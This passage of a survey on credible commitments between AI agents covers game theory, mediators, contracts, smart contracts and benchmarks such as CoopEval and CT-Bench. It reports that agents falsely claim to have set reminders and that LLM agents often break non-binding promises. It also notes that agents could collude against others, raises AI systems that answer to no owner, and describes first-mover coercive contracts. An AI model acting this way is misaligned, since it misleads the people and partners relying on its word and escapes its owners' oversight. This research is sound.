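It is less certain how much of this comes from the content of the messages. Without messages, two of the four models, Qwen and Granite, switched actions on more than 90% of moves, even in a game where one action is always better. Much of the average improvement comes from ending this alternation. When the experimenters replayed past games with one message changed, unrelated text steadied Falcon's choices about as much as its partner's real message did. For Qwen, the real message worked better, but unrelated text still had more than half as much effect.

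### Promises that fail without a betrayal

All of these games assume that an agent can do what it announces, but outside a game it may be unable to. For example, a chatbot that runs only when its user writes to it cannot keep a promise to send a reminder tomorrow morning. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) call this an empty commitment, which is a promise of later action that the agent's tools and running conditions give it no way to carry out. The agent might lack the right tool, might not be running at the right time, or might promise something on behalf of a person it cannot direct.

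Two related failures also leave the other side expecting something that will not happen. An agent may have a scheduling tool but promise a reminder without using it, or it may report that it has set a reminder when it has not. An observer can detect all three failures as soon as the agent speaks, without waiting for the promise to fall due, by comparing what the agent said with the tools it had and how it used them.

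Tang and colleagues tested this with 293 requests for reminders, callbacks and similar services. Four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters failed in one of these ways in 45.9% of responses when they had no tools and no information about when they would run. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4%, though it also judged the responses, including its own. These rates do not describe ordinary use, because the researchers chose requests that invite such promises and wrote about half of them from templates after finding almost none in records of real chats.

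Telling the open-weight models when they could run and what they could remember cut their failures nearly in half on requests they could not carry out. It made no difference when they had a scheduler, because the remaining failures came from not using it. Checking each reply and rewriting the faulty ones removed more failures. With this method, the models also refused fewer requests they could have met than they did under a strict written rule.

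The same failure could occur between AI systems. Suppose A promises B that it will release some data at noon, but nothing will start A running at noon. Neither good motives nor a large deposit would get the data released. B therefore needs to check that A can keep the promise before it considers A's motives.

An agent can also break a promise because it is mistaken about who can release it from that promise. Tang and colleagues define a commitment as an action that one party owes another, under some condition and within some time, unless released. In Schelling's definition, the power to release belongs to the party that received the promise. Suppose A promises B not to sell a dataset before Friday, and on Wednesday A's own operator writes that the promise no longer matters. If A then sells, it has broken its promise to B, although it may sincerely report that it was free to sell. If B had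 sent the message, A would have been free to sell. A test that compares only the promise with the sale could not distinguish these cases. No one in the games above can release an agent from its promise, so their break rates don't measure this kind of mistake.

### A short test protocol

Someone who has to decide whether to rely on an agent's word can combine the useful parts of these designs.

1. List what the agent needs in order to keep the promise, such as a tool, a memory or a way to start running at the right time. If something is missing, fix that first, because the promise is empty whatever the agent intends.
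2. Write down who owes what to whom, by when, and who may cancel it. Include some runs in which the wrong party tries to cancel.
3. Set up cases in which breaking the promise pays, and vary how much it pays. Add cases in which keeping it pays anyway, to see how much difference temptation makes.
4. Let the agent write its own promise in some runs and assign it one in others. Record its private plan, its words, its action and everyone's payoffs.
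5. Run the same cases with no promise at all. If the agent acts in the same way, its promise had no effect on what it did.
6. Use the instructions and the partners that the agent will have in practice. An agent told only to maximize its payoff may behave differently from one told to honour its agreements, and a test among its own copies may miss how other models would treat it.
7. Report each kind of case separately, with the number of independent trials. Even 20 trials without a single break are compatible with a true break rate of up to about 14%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. Repeat the test whenever either side changes its model.
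8. Compare the break rate with what the other side stands to lose. In the Prisoner's Dilemma set out earlier, suppose Column moves first and Row has promised to return cooperation. Column gets 2 if Row keeps its word, 0 if Row breaks it, and 1 by defecting at the start, so it should cooperate only if it expects Row to keep the promise more than half the time. If a broken promise would cost Column 9 points instead of 1, Row would have to keep its word more than nine times in ten.

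## Making a broken promise costly: repetition, mediators and contracts

An agent whose word alone is unreliable can still make a believable promise if it would lose more than it gained by breaking it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma set out earlier, cheating a cooperative partner raises a player's payoff from 2 to 3, so the penalty must be more than one point. The penalty may be the loss of later dealings or a payment under a contract. A third party that plays on the agents' behalf can also ensure that nobody gains by cheating.

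### The value of another round

Suppose Row and Column play the game repeatedly, with a fixed chance δ (delta) of another round after each one. Both follow a strategy called grim trigger, in which each player cooperates until either one defects, and then defects in every later round.

If Row keeps cooperating, it gets 2 in every round. If it defects now, it gets 3 in this round and 1 in every later one. It gains one point today and loses one point in each round that follows. The expected number of later rounds is δ + δ² + δ³ and so on, which adds up to δ/(1 − δ). Row therefore does best by keeping its promise when

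δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, which means δ ≥ 1/2.

If the chance of another round is exactly 0.5 each time, Row expects one more round and has nothing to gain or lose by cheating. At 0.8 Row expects four more rounds, and at 0.9 it expects nine.

This retaliation is subgame perfect, because an agent whose partner will always defect does best by defecting too. But both sides would earn more by starting afresh after a betrayal, so an agent that expects forgiveness has little to fear from cheating. Permanent retaliation also punishes mistakes as harshly as betrayals. If there is a 5% chance in each round that one side defects by accident, cooperation has only about a 60% chance of lasting ten rounds. Milder retaliation can be enough to deter cheating. With δ at 0.8, an agent that gains one point by cheating loses about 1.95 points on average (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512) from three rounds of mutual defection.

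The players must also not know which round will be the last. If they do, they will defect in that round and therefore in every round before it, as in Myerson's two-round example. Even when the last round is unknown, repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because two agents that each expect the other to defect in every round will both defect and keep getting a payoff of 1.

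### When one round outweighs the rest

Suppose one round has much higher stakes, with all its payoffs multiplied by X. Cheating in that round gains X points, but the expected later loss is unchanged. When δ is 0.9, that loss is nine points, so cheating is the better choice if X is greater than nine. When δ is 0.8, the loss is four points, so X only has to be greater than four.

For AI systems that compete for resources, a high-stakes round might be a chance to seize most of what the other side has. Leskelä argues that in a contest for expansion, agents expect fewer future dealings as the stakes rise, because wiping out the other players becomes possible. If the stakes triple while δ falls from 0.9 to 0.5, an agent that cheats gains three points and loses one.

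Cooperation is at risk when the stakes peak, because the current round is then large compared with everything that will follow it. Steady growth in the stakes instead makes the future worth more compared with the present. If every round is worth 10% more than the one before, cooperation can survive with a discount factor δ as low as 0.46.

Rising stakes also make a good record less informative. Leskelä points out that most agents that plan for the very long term would prefer to be honest while the stakes are low, whatever they intend to do later. An agent that has kept a thousand promises worth one point each may be honest, or it may be waiting for a round worth ten. A cautious partner can split large deals into stages, so that no stage is worth more than the future dealings a cheater would lose.

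### Reputation among agents that can change their names

Two agents that will never meet again may still keep their promises if other agents can see what they do. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compares ways to sustain cooperation among LLM agents, gives two conditions for this. Agents must be able to see enough of one another's past dealings, and each must expect to play again, perhaps with a different agent.

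The calculation for repeated play still applies, but only partners who learn of the betrayal can punish it. At δ = 0.8, a cheat expects four more rounds, so to deter cheating, at least one future partner in four must know about the betrayal and refuse to cooperate.

Those partners also need to know why an agent defected. Suppose Row cheats someone and Column then refuses to cooperate with Row. An onlooker who sees only that Column defected may punish Column for punishing a cheat. Tewolde and colleagues use a rule that avoids this mistake to prove that reputation can support cooperation. Every agent starts in good standing. It loses that standing if it defects against a partner in good standing, but not if it defects against a partner in bad standing. To apply the rule, an onlooker must know the standing of an agent's past partners, and of those partners' own partners, and so on back to the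 first round.

With AI agents, it is also difficult to decide who a track record belongs to. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) note in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* that people can start and end AI agents at will, so the agents may lack the stable reputation that long-term cooperation needs.

An agent that can take a new name after cheating escapes the penalty if strangers treat newcomers as honest. Strangers can defend themselves by refusing to cooperate with any new name until it has lost more than one point, but honest newcomers then lose those points too. Deletion is harder to deal with, because an agent whose operator deletes it after a single task has no later rounds to lose, so its own δ is 0.

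Copies also make it hard to decide whom to punish. Suppose a company runs ten thousand agents on one model and one of them cheats. Punishing only that agent has little effect on the company, but punishing all ten thousand means one badly configured copy can ruin the rest. Because the copies share a model, the behaviour of one is some evidence about the others, but their instructions may differ, and an upgrade may change them all. Attaching the record of cheating to the company may work better, since the company lasts longer than any of its agents. That requires a reliable link between each agent and its owner, and agents that give weight to what their owner stands to lose.

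### Letting a mediator play

A mediator is a third party that acts for players who delegate to it, following a rule announced in advance. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009) developed the idea in *Strong mediated equilibrium* for games in which players may choose to act for themselves instead.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a mediator could announce that it will cooperate for both players if both delegate, and will defect on behalf of a player that delegates alone. Each player then has a third option:

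| | Column cooperates | Column defects | Column delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| Row defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Row delegates | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Column acts for itself, Row gets the same by delegating as by defecting. If Column delegates, Row gets 2 by delegating and only 1 by defecting. Delegating is therefore weakly dominant, meaning it is never worse than the alternatives and sometimes better. Row can also delegate first without risk, because the mediator will defect on its behalf against a defector and secure 1. A one-sided promise to cooperate would leave Row with 0 in that case. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because a player certain that the other will defect gains nothing by delegating.

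With more players, the mediator needs a plan for every group that might delegate. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a 2023 paper on training agents to use mediators, formally defines a mediator as a set of messages that each agent may send and a joint strategy for each possible group of senders. Two players can form three such groups, and five players can form 31. According to the same paper, Monderer and Tennenholtz showed that the messages are unnecessary, because a mediator that knows only who has delegated can support the same equilibria. They were mainly interested in arrangements that hold even when several players leave together, which is stricter than requiring that no single player gain by leaving.

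Some mediators can also respond to the actions of players who don't delegate, and *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) studies this type. In the example, such a mediator could cooperate with an outsider that cooperates. An honest agent that refuses to hand over control would then get 2, instead of the 0 it gets under the simpler rule. But delegating would no longer always be Row's best choice, because against a cooperating outsider Row would get 2 by delegating and could get 3 by defecting.

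A third party can sometimes help without acting for anyone. According to *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (2023), Monderer and Tennenholtz also showed that a third party can take any Nash equilibrium without randomization and make its strategies dominant by promising payments only for other outcomes. For example, Chicken, with the same payoffs as before, has an equilibrium in which Row stands firm and Column yields. The third party promises Row 2 extra points if both stand firm, and Column 2 extra points if both yield. Row now does best by standing firm whatever Column does, and Column does best by yielding whatever Row does. If both believe the promises, the third party pays nothing. This method cannot secure mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because that outcome is not an equilibrium.

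### Contracts with side payments

A contract with side payments changes the payoffs directly. The players agree that certain actions will trigger a transfer from one to the other, which redistributes points without creating any. Suppose Row and Column agree that each will give the other 2 points if the other cooperates. The transfers cancel out if both cooperate, but if only one does, the defector gives the cooperator 2 points and gets nothing back.

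| With the contract | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Row defects | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Row now gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whether Column cooperates or defects. Any payment above one point makes cooperation Row's better choice whatever Column does. The contract resembles a forfeitable deposit, except that the forfeit goes to the victim. Because Row still gets 2 if Column defects, Row doesn't have to trust Column, only whoever moves the points.

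Contracts can also secure favours that go only one way. Tewolde and colleagues give an example in which A can keep 1 point for itself or give it up so that B gets 10. If B commits by contract to give A 5 points in return, both end up with 5.

Both sides usually have to agree to the contract. Tewolde and colleagues cite a result by the economists Jackson and Wilkie that side payments do not produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma when each player can commit to them unilaterally. The parties also need something to transfer that is worth about as much to the receiver as to the giver. AI systems with very different goals may have few such things, though most would find computing power and money useful.

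### Comparing the four mechanisms

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can support the cooperative outcome in games like these, although for repetition and reputation the chance of further rounds must be high enough. They then tested how close LLM agents come to that outcome in practice. The agents were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. Each was told to maximize its own points.

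The agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used here, a three-player Public Goods game, the Traveler's Dilemma and the Trust Game. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that price. Otherwise the seller with the lower price earns that price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2, so each wants to undercut the other until both reach 2. In the Trust Game, one player decides whether to invest more money with a second player, and the second, without seeing that choice, decides whether to share the returns. They get 10 each if both cooperate and 4 each if neither does. If the first player invests and the second keeps everything, the first gets 0 and the second gets 20.

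In the repetition and reputation conditions, each round had a 0.8 chance of being followed by another, and agents saw results from the last three rounds. In one version of reputation, an agent saw only its new partner's recent rounds. In the other, it also saw those of the partner's past partners, and of their past partners. For mediators and contracts, every agent proposed a design, the group voted, and the winning design applied. The study ran every combination of models three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions.

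On the paper's scale, 0 is what the players earn when everyone defects and 1 is what they earn when everyone cooperates. Rescaling its average payoffs for each game in the same way gives the following scores:

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public Goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust Game | All four | All four after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
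| Reputation, longer record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. Contracts did best overall, largely because of their results in Public Goods, where each agent has two partners who might defect. In the Trust Game, repetition scored higher than either mediators or contracts, but the score doesn't reflect betrayal by the second player. Once the first player invests, the two earn a total of 20 whether or not the second shares, so the score measures only how often the first player invested.

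In the Traveler's Dilemma, cooperation means that both sellers keep their prices high, as a cartel would. Tewolde and colleagues warn that agents could use these mechanisms to collude against everyone else.

The last column shows the results of a simulation in which users switch to better-earning models. All six models start with equal shares of the population, and the shares of the higher earners grow over 1,000 steps. Without a mechanism, this drives out GPT-4o, the most cooperative model, and scores fall. With repetition, mediators or contracts, it favours models that cooperate with one another, and scores rise to nearly 1. This is encouraging, because one might expect competition to favour cheats. However, the simulation includes only six existing models, so it does not show how the mechanisms would fare against an agent built to exploit them. The paper leaves such agents to later work.

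In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Trust Game, 80% to 89% of the mediators that agents proposed made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. The rate was about 22% lower in the other two games. The group adopted only one proposal, so a single good one was often enough. Much of the gap between mediators and contracts came from GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, which often failed to delegate to the winning mediator. The gap disappeared after selection.

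A contract can secure cooperation and still leave one signatory worse off. In Public Goods, Claude averaged 0.85 points under contracts, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 each player gets from full cooperation. Claude's results varied widely between runs, so the size of its loss is uncertain, but Tewolde and colleagues also describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

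### Why cooperation weakened when partners changed

Repetition and the simpler form of reputation differed mainly in whether agents kept the same partner. Changing partners cut the average score from 0.59 to 0.32. In the Traveler's Dilemma, reputation did no better than having no mechanism.

Part of the problem arose in the first round of the reputation games, before any agent had a record. The models other than Gemini defected between 50% and 100% of the time in Public Goods and the Traveler's Dilemma. Later, agents defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round, but they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. A good record therefore brought no advantage over a blank one, and under those conditions reputation cannot give agents a reason to keep promises.

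Tewolde and colleagues suggest that agents may get away with free-riding more easily when their partners keep changing, and that a few uncooperative agents may be enough to undermine cooperation for everyone. Everyone else also has to judge each dispute correctly, which is difficult with a three-round record because the event that would justify a defection may have happened earlier. The agents' reasoning fits this account. Under reputation, 58% of their explanations mentioned uncertainty about what other players intended, and none gave reciprocity as a reason.

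However, agents that could also see the records of past partners scored lower, at 0.23 instead of 0.32. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the simpler record, raising the chance of another round from 0.7 to 0.9 lowered the average payoff from 1.54 to 1.32, even though a longer future should make cheating less attractive. The models therefore probably weren't weighing future losses as the theory assumes. Anyone relying on a public rating system to keep such agents honest should test whether it works.

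### Contracts that agents negotiate themselves

The contracts in CoopEval take effect immediately, in a game with a single choice. Wyse and colleagues built a test called CT-Bench in which one side often has to give something up first and depend on the other later, as in the hold-up problem. Two players cross a four-by-four board of red and blue tiles to reach a goal in the far corner. Each step uses up a chip of the tile's colour. Each player has two green chips for the start and goal tiles, but the rest of one player's chips are all red and the rest of the other's are all blue. A player that reaches the goal earns 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left, and a player that doesn't reach it earns nothing. Together, the two can earn at most 140 points.

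On 20 of the 80 boards, each player can reach the goal alone. On another 20, each needs exactly two chips from the other. On the remaining 40, Red can reach the goal alone but Blue needs help.

Players help each other through "pay for partner" deals, in which each agrees to pay for some of the other's later moves. The deals are not binding, so a player can later refuse to hand over the chip. Six models, instructed to be selfish, played against copies of themselves and on average failed to make 32% of the promised payments. The rates ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3-30B.

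Before play, the agents could also negotiate one of three kinds of contract. A tile contract lists the tiles that each will pay for, and the game then transfers the chips automatically. A player that cannot supply a promised chip gets a score of zero. A points contract requires a player to hand over up to 20 points if it reaches the goal. In the third kind, the agents' whole conversation serves as the contract, and another language model decides before each move whether the agreement covers that move.

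| | No contract | Tile contract | Points contract | Conversation as contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint reward, as a share of the maximum | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Both players reach the goal | 60% | 79% | 62% | 57% |
| Non-binding payments refused or missed | 32% | 29% | 30% | 33% |
| Negotiations that end in a contract | – | 80% | 92% | 87% |

Only the tile contract clearly improved the results. It already covered some of the important tiles, so agents made 38% fewer non-binding deals and had less need to trust each other. They broke the non-binding deals they did make about as often as they did without the contract.

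The tile contract also helped only half of the models. It raised the joint reward from 0.52 to 0.82 for Qwen3-30B, from 0.66 to 0.90 for Qwen3-235B and from 0.72 to 0.88 for GPT-4.1. The reward changed by no more than 0.02 for Haiku and the two Llama models, which already did well. Wyse and colleagues ran each board once per model, except for GPT-4.1, which they ran five times on each board.

In a second version of the game, players swapped chips on the spot, so neither had to wait for the other to deliver. This left less for a contract to secure, and the tile contract raised the average joint reward only from 0.81 to 0.84.

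### Where contracts did not help

On the boards where each player needed the other, both players reached the goal in only 46% of games when the conversation served as the contract, compared with 61% without a contract and 79% with a tile contract. Both kinds of contract covered about 1.3 tiles per player, fewer than the two that each player needed, so the agents still had to make further deals. With the conversation as their contract, they proposed fewer than half as many, seemingly because they treated an incomplete agreement as complete. They cited the existing agreement in 94% of their explanations for declining to trade, compared with 74% under tile contracts.

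Wyse and colleagues do not blame the model that interpreted the agreements, which made three mistakes in 1,155 approved moves. But that check covers only approvals, so it could not reveal cases in which the model refused a move that the agents had agreed on, which is the mistake that would leave a player stranded.

Points contracts gave each player a stake in the other's success, but they worked only modestly. On some boards, one player controls the colour of both tiles next to the goal and can stop helping once its own route is secure. Points contracts reduced the share of deals that player broke from 30% to 21%. They also often favoured one side. On the boards where only Blue needed help, 39% of them gave points to just one player.

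Tile contracts had a different problem on those boards, where they raised Blue's average reward by 68% but brought no significant gain to Red, which could finish alone. On just 6% of these boards, both players did better than they could have alone. A selfish Red has no reason to sign a contract that only helps Blue. Red did not demand anything in return for its help, perhaps because the players would then have had to work out a new route and a new bargain together.

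Contracts can also lower the combined earnings of agents that already trade well. When GPT-4.1 played Haiku on boards where each needed the other, Haiku kept all 81 of its promises and GPT-4.1 kept about three-quarters of its own. Together they earned about 132 points without a contract and about 120 with a tile contract.

The same tile contract protected GPT-4.1 when it played with Qwen3-30B, which broke 127 of its 133 promises. Without a contract, when Qwen moved first, it took GPT-4.1's help, finished, and stopped cooperating, which left GPT-4.1 with an average of 3 points and Qwen with 52. With the contract, GPT-4.1 earned 49 and Qwen 65. Qwen also gained from being unable to cheat, because GPT-4.1 could then safely cooperate with it.

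### Who enforces the contract

In both benchmarks, the game software carries out the contracts and no player can interfere. Outside a game, someone has to enforce them. Wyse and colleagues point to human legal systems, where a contract gives an outside authority a record of what the parties agreed. Two shopping agents can rely on a marketplace or a court, but if two systems of comparable power have no authority above them, a powerful signatory may refuse to pay.

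AI systems could try to create a central authority that punishes those who break agreements. Leskelä considers this option but notes that the scenario would then no longer be truly multipolar. The systems would also face a new commitment problem, because they would need a reason to believe that the authority, which is more powerful than the parties it polices, would punish only cheats.

Leskelä gives more attention to an arbitrator that judges whether a party really intends to keep its commitments but does not punish violations. Several systems of similar ability could build it together, so that none could secretly bias it. The arbitrator would probably need far more computing power than any of them, and would have to grow as they did. They would supply its resources from what they gained through their agreements, and Leskelä is unsure that those gains would be large enough. She adds that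 they might need the arbitrator only during an unstable early period.

A larger group can enforce agreements without a superior. If one of five equally strong systems cheats, the other four can stop trading with it. But each of the four loses by giving up that trade and would rather leave the punishment to the others, so punishing the cheat is itself a Public Goods game. The four can treat anyone who keeps trading with the cheat as a cheat too, but this requires the kind of detailed record that LLM agents used badly in CoopEval.

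Two systems on their own have no wider group to enforce a contract between them. They can hand the payments to a program that neither can stop, such as a smart contract, if it controls everything they need to transfer. Otherwise, the contract depends on the value of their future dealings. Written terms make clear what counts as a breach, but the penalty is still the loss of later cooperation, so a system can still gain by cheating in a round that is worth enough.

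### What owners' liability adds

AI agents that trade today usually have owners, and courts can make those owners pay. Holding owners liable for their agents' broken contracts would therefore let courts enforce agreements even between equally strong agents. It would also ease the reputation problem, because a company cannot escape a debt by deleting or renaming the agent that incurred it.

The penalty must be large enough to deter cheating even though some cheats are never caught. In the contract above, a defector gains 1 point by cheating and owes the victim 2. If the victim can collect in more than half of cases, the expected payment exceeds the gain. If it can collect in only one case in four, the payment must be above 4 points.

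Liability falls on the owner, so it changes the agent's behaviour only if the owner acts to change it. An agent told to maximize its profit on a single deal may ignore a court judgment against its owner two years later. An owner who expects to pay has a reason to change those instructions, test whether the agent keeps its promises or limit which contracts it can sign. If the agent doesn't follow its owner's instructions, the owner may pay damages and the agent may still cheat again.

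The penalty also cannot exceed what the owner has. If a small company's agent could gain more by cheating than the whole company is worth, the company has little to fear from a lawsuit, so its partners may want insurance or a deposit before they deal with it. An owner has even less to fear if no one can identify them or their government ignores foreign judgments. If an AI system no longer answers to any owner, its victims have no one to sue.

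## Locking in future actions with devices, delegates and checked software

When nobody can impose a large enough penalty for breaking a promise, an AI system may need to give up its power to break it. The system can set up a machine that acts without its involvement, appoint a delegate with different goals, merge with the other side, or give software control of what it has promised. The other side must then trust the machine, delegate or software instead of the system's motives, which helps only if these are easier to check than the motives.

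### Automatic devices

The simplest way to lock in a future action is to build a mechanism that responds to events in a fixed way. An observer may be able to understand such a mechanism even if the agent that built it is too complex to understand. Leskelä's example is the nuclear control systems that the Soviet Union presumably built during the Cold War. Sensor readings alone could trigger them, so retaliation would need hardly any human involvement. An attacker could no longer hope that the survivors would see retaliation as pointless and hold back. It is unclear why the Soviet government told outsiders little about these systems, since a device cannot deter attackers who don't know about it.

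A device that acts without human judgement also acts on false alarms. Leskelä notes that unforeseen details such as unusual weather have nearly caused accidental nuclear launches. If a device has a 1% chance each year of mistaking something harmless for an attack, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 years is about 40%. Letting a person overrule the device reduces this risk, but then an attacker can hope that the person will choose not to retaliate.

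The builder must also know how others behave to choose the right trigger. Suppose an AI system sets a device to destroy a shared database if anyone tampers with it. Another system's routine update might look like tampering, and the less the builder knows about that system, the more likely this mistake becomes. A clever builder can also get around its own device, for example by visibly locking away one copy of a weapon after hiding another.

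Simple devices can't represent most useful agreements, such as a promise to deliver work of acceptable quality. Firms and armies sometimes bind themselves by spending money instead, such as on a factory with only one use or on moving troops that would be too costly to recall. This also limits them to a few crude commitments.

The power to give up options can help players coordinate even when nobody uses it. In *Coordinating by Not Committing*, Dutta and Ishii (2013) study games in which each player can first remove some of its own actions, at a small loss of payoff, or give up the right to remove any more. Suppose two systems each get 2 if both adopt protocol X, 1 if both adopt protocol Y, and 0 if they choose differently. Both could end up with Y. But a system that expected this could have removed Y from its own options, which would have led the other to choose X. Its decision to keep Y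 available therefore shows that it expects X, and X is the only outcome the model predicts. The result holds for pure coordination games like this one but not for games in general.

### Delegates with different goals

A delegate can handle situations too complicated for an automatic device. In strategic delegation, a principal appoints an agent whose goals differ from its own, so that the agent will want to do what the principal could not credibly promise or threaten to do. Leskelä traces the formal idea to Vickers (1985), who treated the choice of an agent as a game played before the main one. Her example, from Fershtman and Judd (1987), is a manager whose job is to keep a company in its market regardless of profit.

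Suppose A is the only seller of a service and earns 10. B is considering whether to enter the market. If B enters and A shares the market, each earns 5. If A starts a price war, A earns 2 and B loses 1. A would rather share, so its threat of a price war is not credible and B enters. Now suppose A hands its pricing to a delegate whose only goal is to keep as many customers as possible. A price war keeps more customers than sharing does, so the delegate would fight. B stays out, and A earns 10 instead of 5.

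This works only if B can verify the delegate's instructions. Once B has entered, A would gain 3 points by telling the delegate to share the market after all. If B thinks the delegate will fight with probability p, B expects 5(1 − p) − p, or 5 − 6p, from entering. B therefore stays out only if p is above 5/6, which means it has to be more than 83% sure that the delegate has the goal A claims and that A can't change that goal or overrule the delegate.

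Leskelä, citing Oesterheld and Conitzer (2019), notes that a principal's commitment to its delegate's new goals must already be credible. A delegate as complex as its principal may also be just as hard to interpret. One remedy is to train a delegate for a single negotiation while the other side watches. But a more capable system may then have to carry out the deal, and the other side would need a reason to trust that system too.

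Delegation can also backfire. If both players in Chicken send delegates that care only about standing firm, both get 0.

### Merging goals or building a joint successor

Two agents could also remove the conflict between their goals. Leskelä describes an idea, which she credits to Dai (2009, 2019), for transparent systems whose goals take the form of a utility function, a formula that scores every outcome. They could form a reliable alliance by merging their formulas. They might adopt the combined goal themselves, or build a joint successor to pursue it and give that successor their resources. In the earlier two-period example, B would then no longer be a separate agent that could demand more once it was strong.

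The parties would still have to agree on the formula, and weighting their utilities in proportion to the binding split can fail to reproduce that split. In that example, A got 1.6 of the 2 units and B got 0.4, so the weights would be 0.8 on A's utility and 0.2 on B's. If each side values every unit equally and A's share is x, the successor maximizes 0.8x + 0.2(2 − x) by giving A everything. B would have done better by fighting, which was worth 0.3 to it.

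The same weights can work if each extra unit is worth less than the one before. With logarithmic utilities, for example, the successor maximizes 0.8 ln x + 0.2 ln(2 − x) by choosing x = 1.6. Otherwise, the parties need to write the split into the successor's goal.

They also face a new commitment problem during the handover. Each has to check that the successor has the agreed goal and that the other side has not kept resources or a copy of itself in reserve. A large trained network may not contain a compact formula that anyone could merge. And if the parties make a mistake in the successor's goal, they may no longer have the power to correct it.

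### Smart contracts and the people who run them

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a record that many computers maintain together. The program can hold funds and release them by fixed rules, and anyone can inspect it. After deploying it, the creator no longer controls how it runs. Two AI systems could each lock up a deposit in such a program, which would pay the victim if either broke their agreement.

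Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, argue that researchers who study cooperation between AI systems should learn from how these devices perform when people can gain large sums by exploiting them. On a blockchain, someone still has to order the transactions and add them to the record. That party can see a trade before it goes through, simulate its effects, and insert its own trade just before or after it to profit at the trader's expense. The profit available in this way is called maximal extractable value, or MEV. An auctioneer can similarly exploit bidders in an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, by reading all the bids and adding a fake one just below the highest.

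A program that enforces its rules perfectly can still act on false information. If A has promised not to break into B's network, someone has to report to the program whether A has broken in, and A may gain by bribing whoever makes that report.

Cryptographic proofs can show that an agent ran the program it committed to, but they take a lot of computation. Sun and colleagues reported in 2023 that the proofs added 10 to 20 times the normal running time for a network the size of GPT-2, an early language model. Most real systems therefore relied on detecting cheating and punishing it afterwards, which fails when one chance to cheat is worth more than the penalty. One such exploit caused a loss of $20 million.

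### When the first contract dictates terms

Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021), in *Game theory on the blockchain*, describe a game as a tree of possible moves. A player that deploys a contract removes some of its own moves from the tree. The chance to deploy first can be a great advantage and is never a disadvantage, because a player can always deploy an empty contract that commits it to nothing.

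*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) describes a game that shows how large the advantage of deploying a contract first can be. Column has a coin and can keep it or give it to Row. Row can then choose to destroy both players. Row would not want to do this, so a threat to do it is not credible and Column keeps the coin. But if Row first deploys a contract that will destroy both players unless Column gives up the coin, Column hands it over. If Column deploys first instead, it can commit to keeping the coin whatever contract Row deploys. Row would then gain nothing by threatening, so Column keeps the coin.

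More generally, the player with the first contract can force another player to accept an outcome if it can threaten that player with something worse. It can also use its contract to punish the other player for deploying the wrong contract. Landis and Schwartzbach illustrate this with the secret letters in which British prime ministers tell submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. Suppose an enemy can read the letter and has already ordered its own submarines to attack if the letter calls for retaliation. A letter ordering retaliation, which is meant to deter an attack, would then cause one. A prime minister who could commit first might secure peace by promising not to retaliate if Britain's enemies made the same promise, and to attack them otherwise.

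The danger extends to ordinary trade. *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (2024) shows that even when several vendors compete for one buyer, the first vendor to deploy a contract can make the buyer pay the full amount the item is worth to the buyer. Landis and Schwartzbach also compare two escrow schemes, which hold a buyer's payment until a trade is complete. In one, the seller can deploy a contract that forces the buyer to deny receiving an item it did receive, and so lose its deposit. The other scheme is safe from such attacks.

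Landis and Schwartzbach call a game Stackelberg resilient if its equilibrium payoffs stay the same when players can deploy contracts in any order. (The economist Heinrich von Stackelberg studied markets in which one firm commits before the others.) They prove that a game that is resilient when all its players can deploy contracts is also resilient when only some can.

The test is hard to run. A player with 20 decisions between two options can keep either option or both each time, which allows up to 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, different contracts. Fast methods exist for two players who can see all earlier moves, but the problem is intractable in general. Designers of marketplaces for AI agents should therefore keep the rules simple enough to check.

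Sun and colleagues expect that once AI agents can deploy contracts, they will compete to deploy the first one, for example by jamming the network to delay others' commitments. They cite an experiment in which agents learned to write contracts for one another, and one learned to take almost all the gains from cooperation.

### Why freely offered payments can fail

As mentioned earlier, side payments may fail when each player offers them separately. *Endogenous games and mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2005) shows that this can happen even if everyone knows all the payoffs and contracts cost nothing.

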